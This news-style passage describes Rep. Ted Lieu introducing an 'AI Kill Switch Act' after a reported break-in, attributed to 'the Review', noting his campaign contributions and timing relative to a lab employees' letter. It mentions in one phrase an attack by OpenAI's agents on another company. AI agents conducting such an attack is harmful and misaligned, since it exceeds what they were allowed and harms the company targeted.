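The break-in also prompted at least one politician to act before the letter existed. Ted Lieu, the California Democrat who in 2024 had wanted to know exactly what threat an AI law would stop, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on July 23. That was two days after the incident became public, by the Review's account, and five days before any lab employee signed the letter. He said the danger was "no longer theoretical". The Review notes that Anthropic is among Lieu's larger campaign contributors, but the reason he gave for the bill was an attack by OpenAI's agents on another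 company.
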